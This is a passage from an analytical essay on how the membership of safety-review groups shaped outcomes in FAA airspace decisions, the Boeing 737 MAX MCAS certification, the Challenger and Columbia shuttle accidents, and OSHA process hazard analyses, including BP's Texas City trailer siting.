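In March 2025 the FAA removed the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts. In January 2026 it told the NTSB that it had analyzed the remaining helicopter operations there, but it had not handed over the analysis when the board finished its report. The NTSB recommended that the FAA put the remaining routes through safety risk management and share the results. It also asked the department's inspector general to audit how air traffic facilities manage safety. After the audit, it wanted the FAA to make sure that every facility does this work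 with "all relevant external stakeholders", but it did not specify who those were.

### The visual-separation panel of March 2026

Early in 2026 the FAA banned visual separation between helicopters and airplanes in the controlled airspace around busy airports. The ban also covers powered-lift aircraft, which take off vertically and then fly on wings. The FAA had already issued the order when a panel met from 24 to 26 March to review its safety implications.

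Acting before a panel meets can be sensible when people have died and the hazard is obvious. A panel is still useful afterward, because a ban can create new hazards. Without visual separation, controllers at Washington must keep helicopters and airliners one and a half miles apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically. Homendy told Congress that applying this standard all the time would probably mean that helicopters often have to hold and more airliners break off their landings, which adds to controllers' workload. High workload in the tower was one of the causes of the 2025 collision. A panel that included controllers and helicopter pilots could estimate how much of the old risk the ban removes and how much new risk it adds, though its members may feel pressure to endorse a rule that is already in force.

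The helicopter trade association VAI attended the panel as a subject matter expert. In a notice published on the panel's second day, it named no other participants and reported no outcome. It told its members that it was there to represent them and would keep pressing for airspace rules that improve efficiency as well as safety. This is normal for a trade association, but it differs from the individual advice that the FAA seeks on its cross-agency teams. An expert who has promised to represent an industry may still be the best source on how the ban affects medical flights, but the other members need to know whether they are hearing expert knowledge or the industry's position.

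### The transfer of Newark's airspace

The Newark case involved a specific change to assess. In July 2024 the FAA moved control of the airspace around Newark Liberty International Airport from its approach control center in New York to the one in Philadelphia, because the New York center had long been short of controllers. In the spring of 2025 the controllers in Philadelphia briefly lost radar and radio contact with the aircraft they were handling, and more outages followed.

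The outages alone do not show that the FAA left anyone out of its risk assessment. A panel with every relevant expert might have wrongly judged a failure of the data lines to be unlikely, or might have identified the danger and recommended a backup that later failed. An investigator would need the panel's own document, with its attendance list, ratings and any written dissents, to tell what happened. The inspector general's audit of the transfer can establish whether anyone was left out only if it examines those records.

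The same records would be needed to test any claim that the controllers' union was excluded. The union could mean that no panel met, that it had no seat, or that its representative attended and was outvoted, and each would call for a different remedy. Some of its objections might also have been outside a panel's scope, because panels judge only risk. A controller could have asked what would happen if the radar feed to Philadelphia failed, but could not have argued that there was a better solution to New York's staffing problem.

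## The Boeing 737 MAX: who assessed the flight-control software

Investigators did get the records for the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, flight-control software pushed the nose down because one sensor was giving a false reading. Boeing had assessed the hazards of that software years earlier, and the FAA had approved the airplane in March 2017.

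Boeing's engineers and pilots and the FAA's staff each assessed parts of the flight-control software at different times, without a single panel responsible for the assessment. Three investigations have reconstructed their work. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) focuses on Boeing's hazard assessment. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) comes from a team the FAA assembled from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, draws on about 600,000 pages of records and is the harshest of the three.

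### How one sensor could push the nose down

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, in reshaped housings. In some maneuvers, they tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. Boeing countered this with aerodynamic changes and software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

A sensor on each side of the fuselage measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle passed a threshold while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS tilted the stabilizer, the movable horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the measured angle was still high five seconds later, MCAS tilted the stabilizer again. The original software used only one of the two sensors at a time, so a sensor that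 read too high could keep setting off MCAS however often the pilots reversed the movement.

On Lion Air flight 610, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The fault set off the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and made the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagree. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. It later did so more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered all but the last few. All 189 people aboard died.

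On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the two sensors' readings differed by 59 degrees. The crew apparently cut the electric power to the stabilizer, as the procedure for a runaway stabilizer requires, but by then they had to keep pulling on the column to hold the airplane level. The power seems to have come back on about half a minute before the crash. MCAS activated once more, and the airplane dived into the ground with 157 people aboard.

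### Boeing's hazard assessment, step by step

Boeing first listed what could happen if MCAS failed or activated when it shouldn't, then rated the severity of each hazard as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The rating determines how strong the safeguards must be. One hazard was a false activation in normal flight that moved the stabilizer as far as MCAS could move it. Boeing rated this "major", meaning an unlikely event that could reduce the pilots' control or increase their workload.

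Boeing rated an MCAS failure in a less common part of the airplane's range of speeds and maneuvers as "hazardous", so its probability could be no more than one in ten million. Boeing's engineers assumed that the airplane would be in that part of the range one time in 1,000 and multiplied this figure by the chance of a failure, which allowed the failure itself to be as common as one in 10,000. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that this was not standard industry practice, because the one-in-1,000 figure was intended for choosing test flights.

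The ratings depended on Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognize a false movement and could counter it with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately re-trim, resetting the stabilizer so that they no longer had to push or pull on the column, and that they would follow any procedure they had memorized.

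The assumed timing came from FAA guidance for test flights, which often allows one second to recognize a fault and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, or a little over one degree in four seconds, which a pilot could easily overcome. But in the two crashes, the first activation lasted nine or ten seconds, enough to move the stabilizer about two and a half degrees at that rate. The joint review found no studies to support the guidance, but it did find a NASA experiment in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the problem.

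Boeing checked its ratings by having pilots respond in an engineering simulator. Its staff made the simulated stabilizer move as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the column grow heavy. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to know how pilots responded to the stabilizer's movement, whatever its cause. It therefore did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the pilots faced no stick shaker or warnings about airspeed or altitude. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect a crew's response.

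Boeing studied sensor faults in a separate analysis of combined failures, but only the worst case, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading. It already considered that case catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis after adding MCAS. It therefore never examined how a single false reading would affect the aircraft through MCAS, although one fault is more likely than two.

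### What changed when MCAS became more powerful

Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds. During flight tests, Boeing found that the airplane handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed, and in March 2016 it decided to extend MCAS to low speeds. Christopher Hart, who chaired the joint review, described this as a change from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one.

Pilots tried the revised system in a motion simulator, and Boeing kept the same severity class. Boeing considered high speed the critical case, so it did not revise its safety analysis of the software. The joint review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis for either of the two later software versions, including the one the FAA certified. Boeing also concluded that repeated false activations were no worse than a single one, because the crew would re-trim after each. In the Lion Air crash,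 the crew re-trimmed many times before losing control.

At about the same time, Boeing removed MCAS from the draft pilots' operating manual. According to the House committee, Boeing told the FAA that MCAS operated only far outside normal flying conditions.

### Who took part, and what they were not told

Boeing's design teams assessed the safety of their own systems. The joint review could not establish whether an independent safety group coordinated their work.

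The NTSB does not identify the pilots in the simulator tests, but they were probably Boeing test pilots. The joint review found that Boeing often relied on its test pilots, including the chief pilot, to validate important design decisions and judge how systems worked together. These pilots knew the airplane well, but a test pilot usually knows which fault is coming and the right response to it. They also depended on engineers whose description of MCAS was scattered across several documents. The simulator tests did not include the alarms that a real sensor fault would cause, so the pilots could not warn that the alarms might hide the problem.

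The House committee's report describes a ten-second MCAS scenario that one of Boeing's test pilots considered "catastrophic". This suggests that someone inside the company knew how dangerous a slow response could be.

Airline pilots appear to have had little or no part in the hazard assessment. When the FAA evaluates the training for pilots moving to a related model, an experienced airline captain flies alongside a test pilot, but this tests the training rather than how ordinary crews cope with failures. After Boeing removed MCAS from the manual, most airline pilots had no reason to know that it existed. They could not have warned Boeing that they would not recognize it, and no one challenged the assumption that crews would quickly identify a runaway stabilizer.

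Human-factors specialists were the most clearly absent group. Boeing did not identify MCAS as subject to the FAA's rule on cockpit equipment and crew performance. Nobody marked it for extra human-factors scrutiny, so nobody designed a human-factors test for it. A specialist might have asked what else the crew would see and hear when the sensor failed, which the simulator tests did not cover. The FAA could not easily make up for this because it had very few human-factors specialists on its certification staff.

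The FAA's engineers knew that MCAS existed, but not how much it could do. Boeing sent them a summary of its hazard assessment too late to influence the design, and kept the details, including important assumptions about pilots, in internal documents. It also did not update the certification plans when it extended MCAS to low speeds. Separate groups at the FAA received fragments of the information, so few people could question how the sensor, the software and the stabilizer worked together. According to the joint review, if the engineers had known the details, they would probably have demanded a formal paper on this new use of the stabilizer. That paper would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the tail surface that pilots move with the column.

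A separate FAA board assessed how much training pilots needed. It did not fully understand MCAS either, and the joint review concluded that the board could not have known its information was inadequate.

### Delegated certification

Boeing employees did much of the FAA's work on the MAX. The FAA lets qualified companies approve designs and documents on its behalf under its Organization Designation Authorization program. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers. The FAA initially kept the review of MCAS safety documents for itself but later delegated it to Boeing.

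Delegation is common around the world and gives regulators access to people who know the design, but those people remain on the company's payroll. Although the joint review did not consider delegation unsafe in itself, it found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who worked on the FAA's behalf. It also found that Boeing's procedures discouraged them from taking a problem directly to the FAA by requiring them to try to settle it inside Boeing's unit first.

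In 2013 Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, emphasizing it as a new function could lead to a "greater certification and training impact". The employees decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system and to keep using the name MCAS internally. They then asked a Boeing engineer authorized to act for the FAA whether this was acceptable, and the engineer agreed.

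### Would different members have prevented the crashes?

The joint review team believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, which is the best evidence that the FAA would have caught the hazard. The reviewers had seen the certification documents and could explain how a closer look would have exposed it. But they were judging something that never happened, and most of them worked for regulators, so they may overestimate what regulators would have caught.

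The FAA's conduct on two occasions suggests that, even with better information, its officials might still have relied on pilots' responses as the main safeguard in 2016. During certification, FAA staff worried that the many small differences between the MAX and the older 737 might together call for more training. Boeing replied that FAA guidance did not require anyone to consider cumulative effects, and the FAA accepted that answer in January 2016. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA knew that a false sensor reading could cause the software to push the nose down repeatedly. It ordered airlines to revise the flight manual and told pilots to use the existing runaway-stabilizer procedure, which again made the pilots' response the main safeguard. The second crash followed four months later.

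Adding airline pilots to the simulator tests might not have been enough either. In a test without the stick shaker and the other warnings, they might have noticed the trim wheel turning and responded well. Even with the warnings, a crew could succeed. On the Lion Air airplane's previous flight, the same fault occurred, and a third pilot riding in the cockpit recognized what was happening and told the crew how to stop it. One or two successful test runs could have reassured Boeing. Exposing the hazard required changing the test as well as the people taking it, and whoever changed the test needed to know which alarms a bad sensor would set off.

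Commercial pressure is another possible explanation. If Boeing wanted to avoid extra training and certification work, it had a reason to play down MCAS to any reviewer. An entry in Boeing's tracking database suggested that cost was a factor in the 2013 plan. New members would have faced the same pressure and might have received the same incomplete description.

Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. In a 2020 letter to the House committee, it said that its employees had repeatedly identified MCAS to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers by name and as a new system. The committee accepted that Boeing had not concealed the software's existence, but argued that it had played down its importance. The Department of Transportation's inspector general similarly found that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification that would activate only in limited conditions, so the FAA did not make it a priority.

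The rules were also weak. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with FAA regulations. If so, a larger group that applied the same guidance, including the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds, could have reached the same result.

A design that depends on one sensor and a quick response from pilots has to allow for ordinary mistakes, though others have blamed the airlines' maintenance and the pilots' ability. A Lion Air mechanic had fitted a refurbished sensor the day before the crash, and the captain of the previous flight did not report that his crew had cut the power to the stabilizer. Better maintenance or a fuller report might have prevented the crash. Both pilots on the Lion Air flight that crashed had more than 4,000 hours on 737s. The NTSB left the analysis of the pilots' actions to the accident investigations. Its chairman, Robert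 Sumwalt, said only that the crews had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA assumed they would, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

Membership was therefore part of the problem, but the evidence does not show that it was the main part. The most useful addition would have been a human-factors specialist with the full failure analysis and enough authority to insist on a realistic test. Without these, the specialist could have attended every meeting without affecting the outcome.

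### The 2020 law and the expert panel

In its review of the airplane's return to service, the FAA (2022) listed three faults in MCAS: the system used a single sensor, could issue repeated commands, and had too much power over the stabilizer. These were design faults that better training could not have removed.

Congress changed how the FAA oversees aircraft certification in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. At an April 2024 hearing, published as *FAA Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Report* (2025), Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, said the law strengthened the FAA's oversight and put it in charge of the company employees who certify aircraft on its behalf. The law also required the FAA to make aircraft manufacturers adopt safety management systems, which are organized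 procedures for finding and controlling hazards. More than three years after the law passed, the FAA was still carrying it out.

The law also created an expert panel to examine Boeing's delegated unit and its safety culture. Michael Bartron and Keith Morgan led the panel, whose members included Tracy Dillinger, who manages safety culture at NASA, and Najmedin Meshkati, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California. Another member, Javier de Luis, is an aerospace engineer who teaches at MIT, and his sister died on the Ethiopian Airlines flight. He brought both technical knowledge and the perspective of a bereaved family, and none of the accounts of the original hazard assessment describes a participant who had both.

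Over almost a year, the panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, interviewed 250 employees at six sites and studied thousands of survey responses. In February 2024 it issued 53 recommendations, without dissent. It found that Boeing's evidence did not show the "foundational commitment to safety" that the company described, and that many employees did not thoroughly understand its safety procedures. Boeing had reorganized its delegated unit to reduce opportunities for retaliation, but interference with the unit's work still occurred. The panel also found that human factors had not been a priority as a technical discipline, although the crashes five years earlier had shown its importance.

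The panel was not asked to investigate particular accidents, so its findings do not establish what caused the MAX crashes. The panel had allowed Boeing six months to produce a plan in response, but the FAA's administrator shortened this to 90 days.

### Newer ways to predict crew error

In 2019 the NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure. It also asked the FAA to develop better methods for checking assumptions about pilots, with help from human-factors experts. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already criticized the available methods in 2002, so even a specialist on the MAX project might not have had a good standard method.

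*Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), published by the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, an industry group, proposes a procedure for predicting crew mistakes. A team breaks a task into steps and lists the mistakes a crew could make at each one. It judges how serious each mistake would be without safeguards, then adds safeguards and judges it again. The work should begin while engineers can still change the design.

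GAMA says the team must cover human factors, flying, system design and system safety. It strongly recommends a different person for each area, with the human-factors specialist as the main author. It also suggests including both test pilots and airline pilots, because they have different experience. If such a team had examined MCAS, the system designer could have explained that one faulty sensor would trigger several alarms. The pilots could then have described how they would respond to the stick shaker, and the safety engineer could have reconsidered the "major" rating.

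Predicting pilots' mistakes also addresses a weakness of simulator tests. Serious mistakes are rare, so a short test may not produce any, and a pilot who knows which mistake is being tested may behave differently. A team that predicts mistakes can look for them without waiting for a pilot to make one.

GAMA offers the procedure as an optional resource. A manufacturer may still give several roles to one person. For certification, the analysis covers only mistakes by qualified pilots in the cockpit, so it would not include a mechanic's mistake in fitting a sensor. The joint review had a similar gap, because the FAA had asked it to consider maintenance but nobody on the team had the expertise.

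## The space shuttle: safety staff absent in 1986 and silent in 2003

A human-factors specialist without the authority to change Boeing's tests might not have helped. NASA's two space shuttle accidents, each of which killed all seven people aboard, raise a similar doubt about safety staff. Nobody from NASA's safety offices joined the argument the evening before Challenger's last launch, in January 1986. In January 2003, safety staff attended the meetings at which NASA discussed possible damage to Columbia.

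### Four levels of review

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters. From December 1982, NASA classed these seals as parts that had no backup and could kill the crew if they failed.

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes four levels of review before a launch. Contractors certified their own parts at Level IV, and project managers at NASA's centers reviewed them at Level III. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, was responsible for Level II, and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters, was responsible for Level I. Forty-eight hours before launch, a mission management team took responsibility for the shuttle's readiness.

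Bad news about the O-rings had stopped at Level III long before the launch. In July 1985, after hot gas had eroded a backup ring on an earlier flight, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center put a "launch constraint", a formal reason not to fly, on the boosters. Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived it for six flights in a row. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the constraint or the waivers.

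### The evening of 27 January 1986

The mission management team called off a launch on 27 January because of crosswinds. It asked everyone involved for any reason not to try again the next morning, and nobody mentioned the boosters. At 2 p.m. the team discussed how temperatures forecast in the low twenties Fahrenheit (about −5 °C) would affect the launch pad's plumbing. Half an hour later, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the booster motors, met to discuss how the cold would affect the O-rings.

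An O-ring had a fraction of a second after ignition to press into its gap and seal it. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared a cold ring to a brick pushed into a crack and a warm one to a sponge. If the first ring sealed late, hot gas could get past it, and by then the second might no longer be able to seal. The coldest launch so far, with the rings at about 53 °F (12 °C), had left the worst soot behind the first ring. But gas had also leaked on a launch at 75 °F, and Boisjoly couldn't quantify the effect of temperature when NASA's managers asked him to.

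Thiokol raised the problem with Marshall by telephone at 5:45 p.m. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, thought the company wanted a delay and suggested warning Aldrich. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought the company had only raised questions that needed study. Reinartz later told the commission that he himself had decided not to take the matter to Level II.

A second call began at 8:45 p.m., with 34 participants at three sites. Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with the rings below 53 °F. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule the night before a launch. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

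Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took thirty. About ten engineers were in the room with four senior managers. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, used photographs and a sketch of the joint to argue against launching, and stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager, then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". The four managers decided to recommend launching. Boisjoly testified that nobody polled him. Lund said that Thiokol normally had to show NASA it was ready to fly, but that night its managers had tried unsuccessfully to prove that the motor would fail.

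When the call resumed, a Thiokol manager read out the new recommendation. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke, so Marshall's managers did not learn that the company's engineers still opposed the recommendation. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay until he was told it was not his concern.

Around 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about rough seas in the booster recovery area but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy told the commission that he considered the issue a Level III matter, already resolved, and that it broke no written launch rule. Moore, Aldrich and the launch director all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection. These officials accepted the risk without having seen the analysis, and the commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched that day if they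 had known all the facts.

### What a safety representative could have added

In its chapter on safety, the Rogers Commission wrote that it was surprised, after many hours of testimony, that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. "No one thought to invite a safety representative" to the teleconference, and none sat on the mission management team during the countdown.

The engineers on the call had already described the hazard, so a safety representative would have had to help in another way. Someone from outside the project might have asked each engineer for a view or telephoned Aldrich. But Marshall's safety office reported to the center's director of science and engineering, whose deputy, Hardy, had just called the engineers' advice appalling. Its representative would have had to contradict a superior.

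The representative might also have been poorly informed. The boosters' main joints had shown one O-ring problem in the first nine flights, then problems on more than half of the next sixteen. Wiley Bunn, who ran Marshall's safety office, said the data "just jumps off the page at you" when someone assembles it properly, but nobody had done so. His office had also kept labelling the joint on problem reports as if it had a working backup.

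The commission believed that an effective safety organization could have prevented the accident. It was referring to years of competent work, which one more person on a telephone call could not have replaced. A standing panel on crew safety, with members from engineering, project management and the astronaut office, met 24 times between 1974 and 1978. In 1981, NASA merged it into a group that took over neither its members nor its functions. The commission thought the old panel might have identified the kinds of problems behind the accident.

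Even direct access to Aldrich did not guarantee that he would recognize an objection. On the morning of the launch, managers from Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told him that ice on the pad was an unknown danger and that they could not assure a safe flight. The ice did not cause the accident, but the president of Rockwell's space transportation division later said that the company had considered the launch unsafe. Aldrich had thought the managers were expressing a reservation rather than asking him to stop the launch. The commission agreed that Rockwell's position was ambiguous.

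### Columbia: safety staff in the room

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam roughly two feet long broke off the external fuel tank. It hit the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour, according to a NASA case study (2013). The orbiter broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February.

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), engineers from NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team during the flight to estimate the damage from the strike. A contractor's safety representative joined the team. The mission management team, led by Linda Ham, decided what to do about the findings. Its rules required daily meetings, but it met only five times during the flight. The board found that safety staff attended both groups' meetings but did not act as an independent source of questions. SlashGear's *The Columbia Disaster*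 quotes the board's summary of them as "present but passive".

The engineers needed to know exactly where the foam had hit, and nobody had a clear picture. Three requests for images of the wing in orbit went up by different routes:

| Who asked | Whom they asked | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| The head of the group analyzing launch film | Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager | Hale asked the military to start planning |
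| A contractor's manager, for engineers on the debris team | Lambert Austin, a shuttle manager | Austin asked the military what it would need |
| Rodney Rocha, co-chair of the debris team | His own engineering managers | Shuttle managers took it for a non-critical wish |

On 22 January Ham learned of the calls to the military and asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for images. They said no, but she did not ask the debris team. NASA withdrew the request to the military within 90 minutes of making it. The engineers then heard that they would have to show a "mandatory" need for the images, although they wanted them to find out how serious the damage was. Rocha wrote an email saying the refusal was "bordering on irresponsible" but never sent it, because he did not want to jump the chain of command.

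That day, a manager in NASA's headquarters safety office called two senior safety officials about the images. Both could have intervened, but neither acted to obtain the images. One said he had been told the strike was "in-family", meaning within past experience. The other, Bryan O'Connor, NASA's highest-ranking safety official, said he would defer to the shuttle's managers.

The debris team presented its results on 24 January to a room so full that people lined the hallway. The team had found no threat to the flight but stressed how uncertain that finding was. An hour later a manager summarized the results aloud for the mission management team, without the charts, and nobody there asked a technical question.

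Other expertise was missing too. The engineer who ran the damage model had used it only twice before and did not consult the more experienced staff in California. The model was also being applied to foam about 400 times larger than the pieces used to validate it. Shuttle managers relied on a specialist in heat-resistant tiles who played down the strike. He was not an expert on the carbon panels along the wing's front edge, where the first analysis suggested the foam might have hit. A carbon-panel expert at Ham's meetings might have been more useful than another safety officer.

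Before the board finished its work, its chairman told Congress that nobody knew whether better images would have changed the outcome, the journalist Tim Furniss reported.

### Is a seat enough?

Columbia shows that giving safety staff a seat does not always prevent this kind of failure, since they had seats in 2003 and the head of safety was asked directly.

Safety staff did sometimes raise concerns. In 1992, after something had gouged a wing panel on Atlantis, the safety office was still expressing concern at the management team's meeting two days before the next launch. The team cleared the launch anyway. At a review in late 2002, O'Connor himself asked for a hazard assessment of foam loss. But safety staff had no evident power to hold a flight until someone answered their concerns.

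Challenger is harder to interpret because nobody can know what an absent person would have done. A safety officer with a separate line to headquarters could have told Moore that Thiokol's engineers objected, and according to the launch director's testimony, that would have been enough to stop the launch. The officer Marshall could have sent had no such independent line, which would have been the useful part of having a safety officer present.

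The two cases are also not a controlled comparison. Postponing Challenger would have set the launch back a day or so. For Columbia, Ham had said that little could be done even if the damage was bad, and people ask fewer questions when they think the answers can't help.

### Vaughan's rival explanation

The sociologist Diane Vaughan puts more weight on what everyone in the room had come to regard as normal than on who was there. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her book discussed in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, describes how this happens. A part behaves in a way its designers did not intend. Engineers study the problem, find some margin and approve the next flight, which lands safely. They take that success as evidence that the problem is acceptable, and compare the next, slightly worse case with recent flights instead of the original design. Vaughan calls this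 the "normalization of deviance", and it can happen without anyone breaking a rule or hiding anything.

Much of the evidence fits this explanation. Marshall's managers believed they had ample margin to fly with eroded O-rings. Even Boisjoly's main chart on the evening before the Challenger launch included the reasons for continuing to fly, and he told the commission that he had been comfortable within the range of past experience. The external tank's designers meant it to shed no debris, but debris hit the shuttle on every flight, and NASA came to treat the damage as a maintenance matter. The part of the tank that lost foam on Columbia's last flight had lost foam on six known earlier flights. After the sixth, in October 2002, NASA for the first time did not log the loss as an anomaly, and it flew the next mission before finding the cause.

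Moore and Aldrich knew nothing because the people who knew were not in their meetings and nobody passed the message on. Absence does not explain why Marshall's safety office missed a trend in its own data, or why safety staff in 2003 sat through the discussion of the foam without challenging it. Vaughan's account explains both, because a safety officer who has attended years of reviews will have learned everyone else's idea of what is normal. If she is right, a panel needs at least one person who has not been through those reviews, or a fixed limit that its members can't adjust.

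Vaughan's account is less convincing about the teleconference, because Thiokol's engineers noticed that the cold was outside their experience and said so, whereas members of groups in experiments on information sharing often keep what they know to themselves. Vaughan argues that the managers held the engineers to the usual standard of evidence, which they could not meet without numbers. Hardy's testimony supports her, because he said the discussion was like many others before a flight. But Lund and Boisjoly said that NASA had reversed the usual burden of proof. The commission sided with them and concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer.

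The Columbia board adopted much of Vaughan's view and concluded that both shuttles were lost partly through failures of NASA's organization. The board's agreement is weaker support for her view than it looks because, according to a NASA history volume (2006), it gave organizational causes equal importance partly at her urging.

### An independent technical authority

In *The Accident's Organizational Causes*, a chapter of its report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis. The board had expected to find them deeply engaged at every level of shuttle management. It recommended an independent technical authority, a body of engineers funded directly by headquarters and not responsible for the shuttle's cost or schedule. This body would set the technical requirements, have sole power to waive them, decide what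 counted as an anomaly, and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch.

Under such a rule, Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint six times, and shuttle managers could not have decided among themselves that lost foam was no longer an anomaly. The proposal took specific decisions away from the people with a schedule to meet, whereas adding another person to their meetings would have left those decisions with them.

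NASA created independent engineering capacity and made the mission management team's work more structured, according to BTW Media. Shuttles flew again in July 2005, after an outside task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the board's 15 conditions for returning to flight. On that first flight, a large piece of foam came off another part of the tank, and NASA grounded the shuttles again to redesign the tank.

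Before the next launch, in 2006, NASA's chief engineer and O'Connor, still the head of safety, both recommended against flying because of the remaining foam. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. He knew who objected and why when he accepted the risk. The flight landed safely, but that doesn't prove he was right, since most earlier flights that lost foam had also landed safely.

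## Chemical plants and medicines: membership fixed by law and its measured effects

NASA chose who came to its shuttle meetings, but US federal law has specified part of the membership of chemical plants' hazard reviews since 1992. Law also reserves a seat on the committees that advise on new medicines. Those committees vote in public, so researchers have been able to compare how different members vote.

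### What the law requires of a chemical plant's team

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, requires employers whose plants hold large quantities of toxic, reactive, flammable or explosive chemicals to analyze the hazards of each process and update the analysis at least every five years. Paragraph (e)(4) of the rule, in the eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, requires a team with expertise in engineering and process operations to do this work. At least one member must be an employee with experience and knowledge of the specific process, and one member must know the method of analysis that the team is using.

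The last requirement matters because the methods are fairly technical. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the team applies a series of guide words to each part of the process. For example, applying "more" to the liquid in a tower leads the team to ask how the tower could overfill and where the liquid would go. Even an engineer who knows the tower well may never ask this unless someone keeps the team to the procedure.

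The FAA mostly tells organizers which offices and groups to invite, whereas OSHA specifies kinds of knowledge. OSHA's rule sets no minimum team size, and one plant engineer who has learned HAZOP could meet several of the requirements. The employee who knows the process need not be an operator who runs it at night. The rule doesn't guarantee a place for anyone who maintains the safeguards or anyone whom an explosion would hurt. Employers must consult employees and their representatives about the analysis and let them see it, which is weaker than giving them a seat on the team. Employers must also tell contractors' companies about known fire, explosion and toxic hazards, but the rule's paragraph on contractors gives those companies and their workers no part in the analysis.

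Between the five-yearly studies, a plant must consider the effect on safety and health before it alters a process or a facility that affects one. The rule's paragraph on managing change does not specify who must do this.

### Who reviewed the trailers at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a distillation tower while restarting part of the plant. Flammable liquid escaped through relief valves into a disposal drum, filled the drum and spouted from its open stack. An idling vehicle probably ignited the vapor, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

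All 15 people killed were in or around temporary office trailers, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. The board interviewed 370 witnesses. Contractors overhauling a different unit across the road used the trailers, and the refinery had chosen the trailers' location mainly for convenience.

BP's procedure was stricter than the federal rule because it required a hazard analysis for every change that went through review. In September 2004 a team reviewed the first trailer, a double-width wooden office. They brainstormed what-if questions and then filled in a checklist, where they correctly answered yes to whether the trailer would stand within 350 feet of a process unit. They therefore had to analyze the location with a workbook written by Amoco, the refinery's former owner.

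No one on the team had been trained to use the workbook or understood how to do the analysis. Instead, they attached a drawing of the trailer's interior and measured the trailer's distance from a warehouse. Contractors moved into the trailer around November, while two of the team's safety actions were still unfinished. The superintendent of the nearby unit never approved the change.

Nine more trailers arrived early in 2005. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that BP had conducted no review for any of them. However, BP's *Fatal Accident Investigation Report* (2005), an interim report issued seven weeks after the explosion, says the company approved a review of the later trailers on 15 February. The board's account is probably more reliable, since it came after a much longer investigation. The board also reported that BP later determined that most of the refinery's office trailers had bypassed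 the review process.

### What expertise was missing

The team for the first trailer needed someone who could use the siting workbook, but the federal requirement for a member who knows the method might not have ensured that it had one. The workbook came into use only after the checklist, so a team that could run a what-if session and complete the checklist could claim to meet the requirement.

A trained member might well have had the trailer moved. The workbook let users disregard a building if its occupants together spent fewer than 200 hours a week there, averaged over a year, and the refinery excluded nearly all its trailers for low occupancy. But 13 people normally used this trailer. If each worked there forty hours a week for half the year, the average would be 260 hours, so the refinery should have analyzed the trailer further. It stood 120 feet from the disposal drum, about a third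 of the workbook's minimum acceptable distance for trailers.

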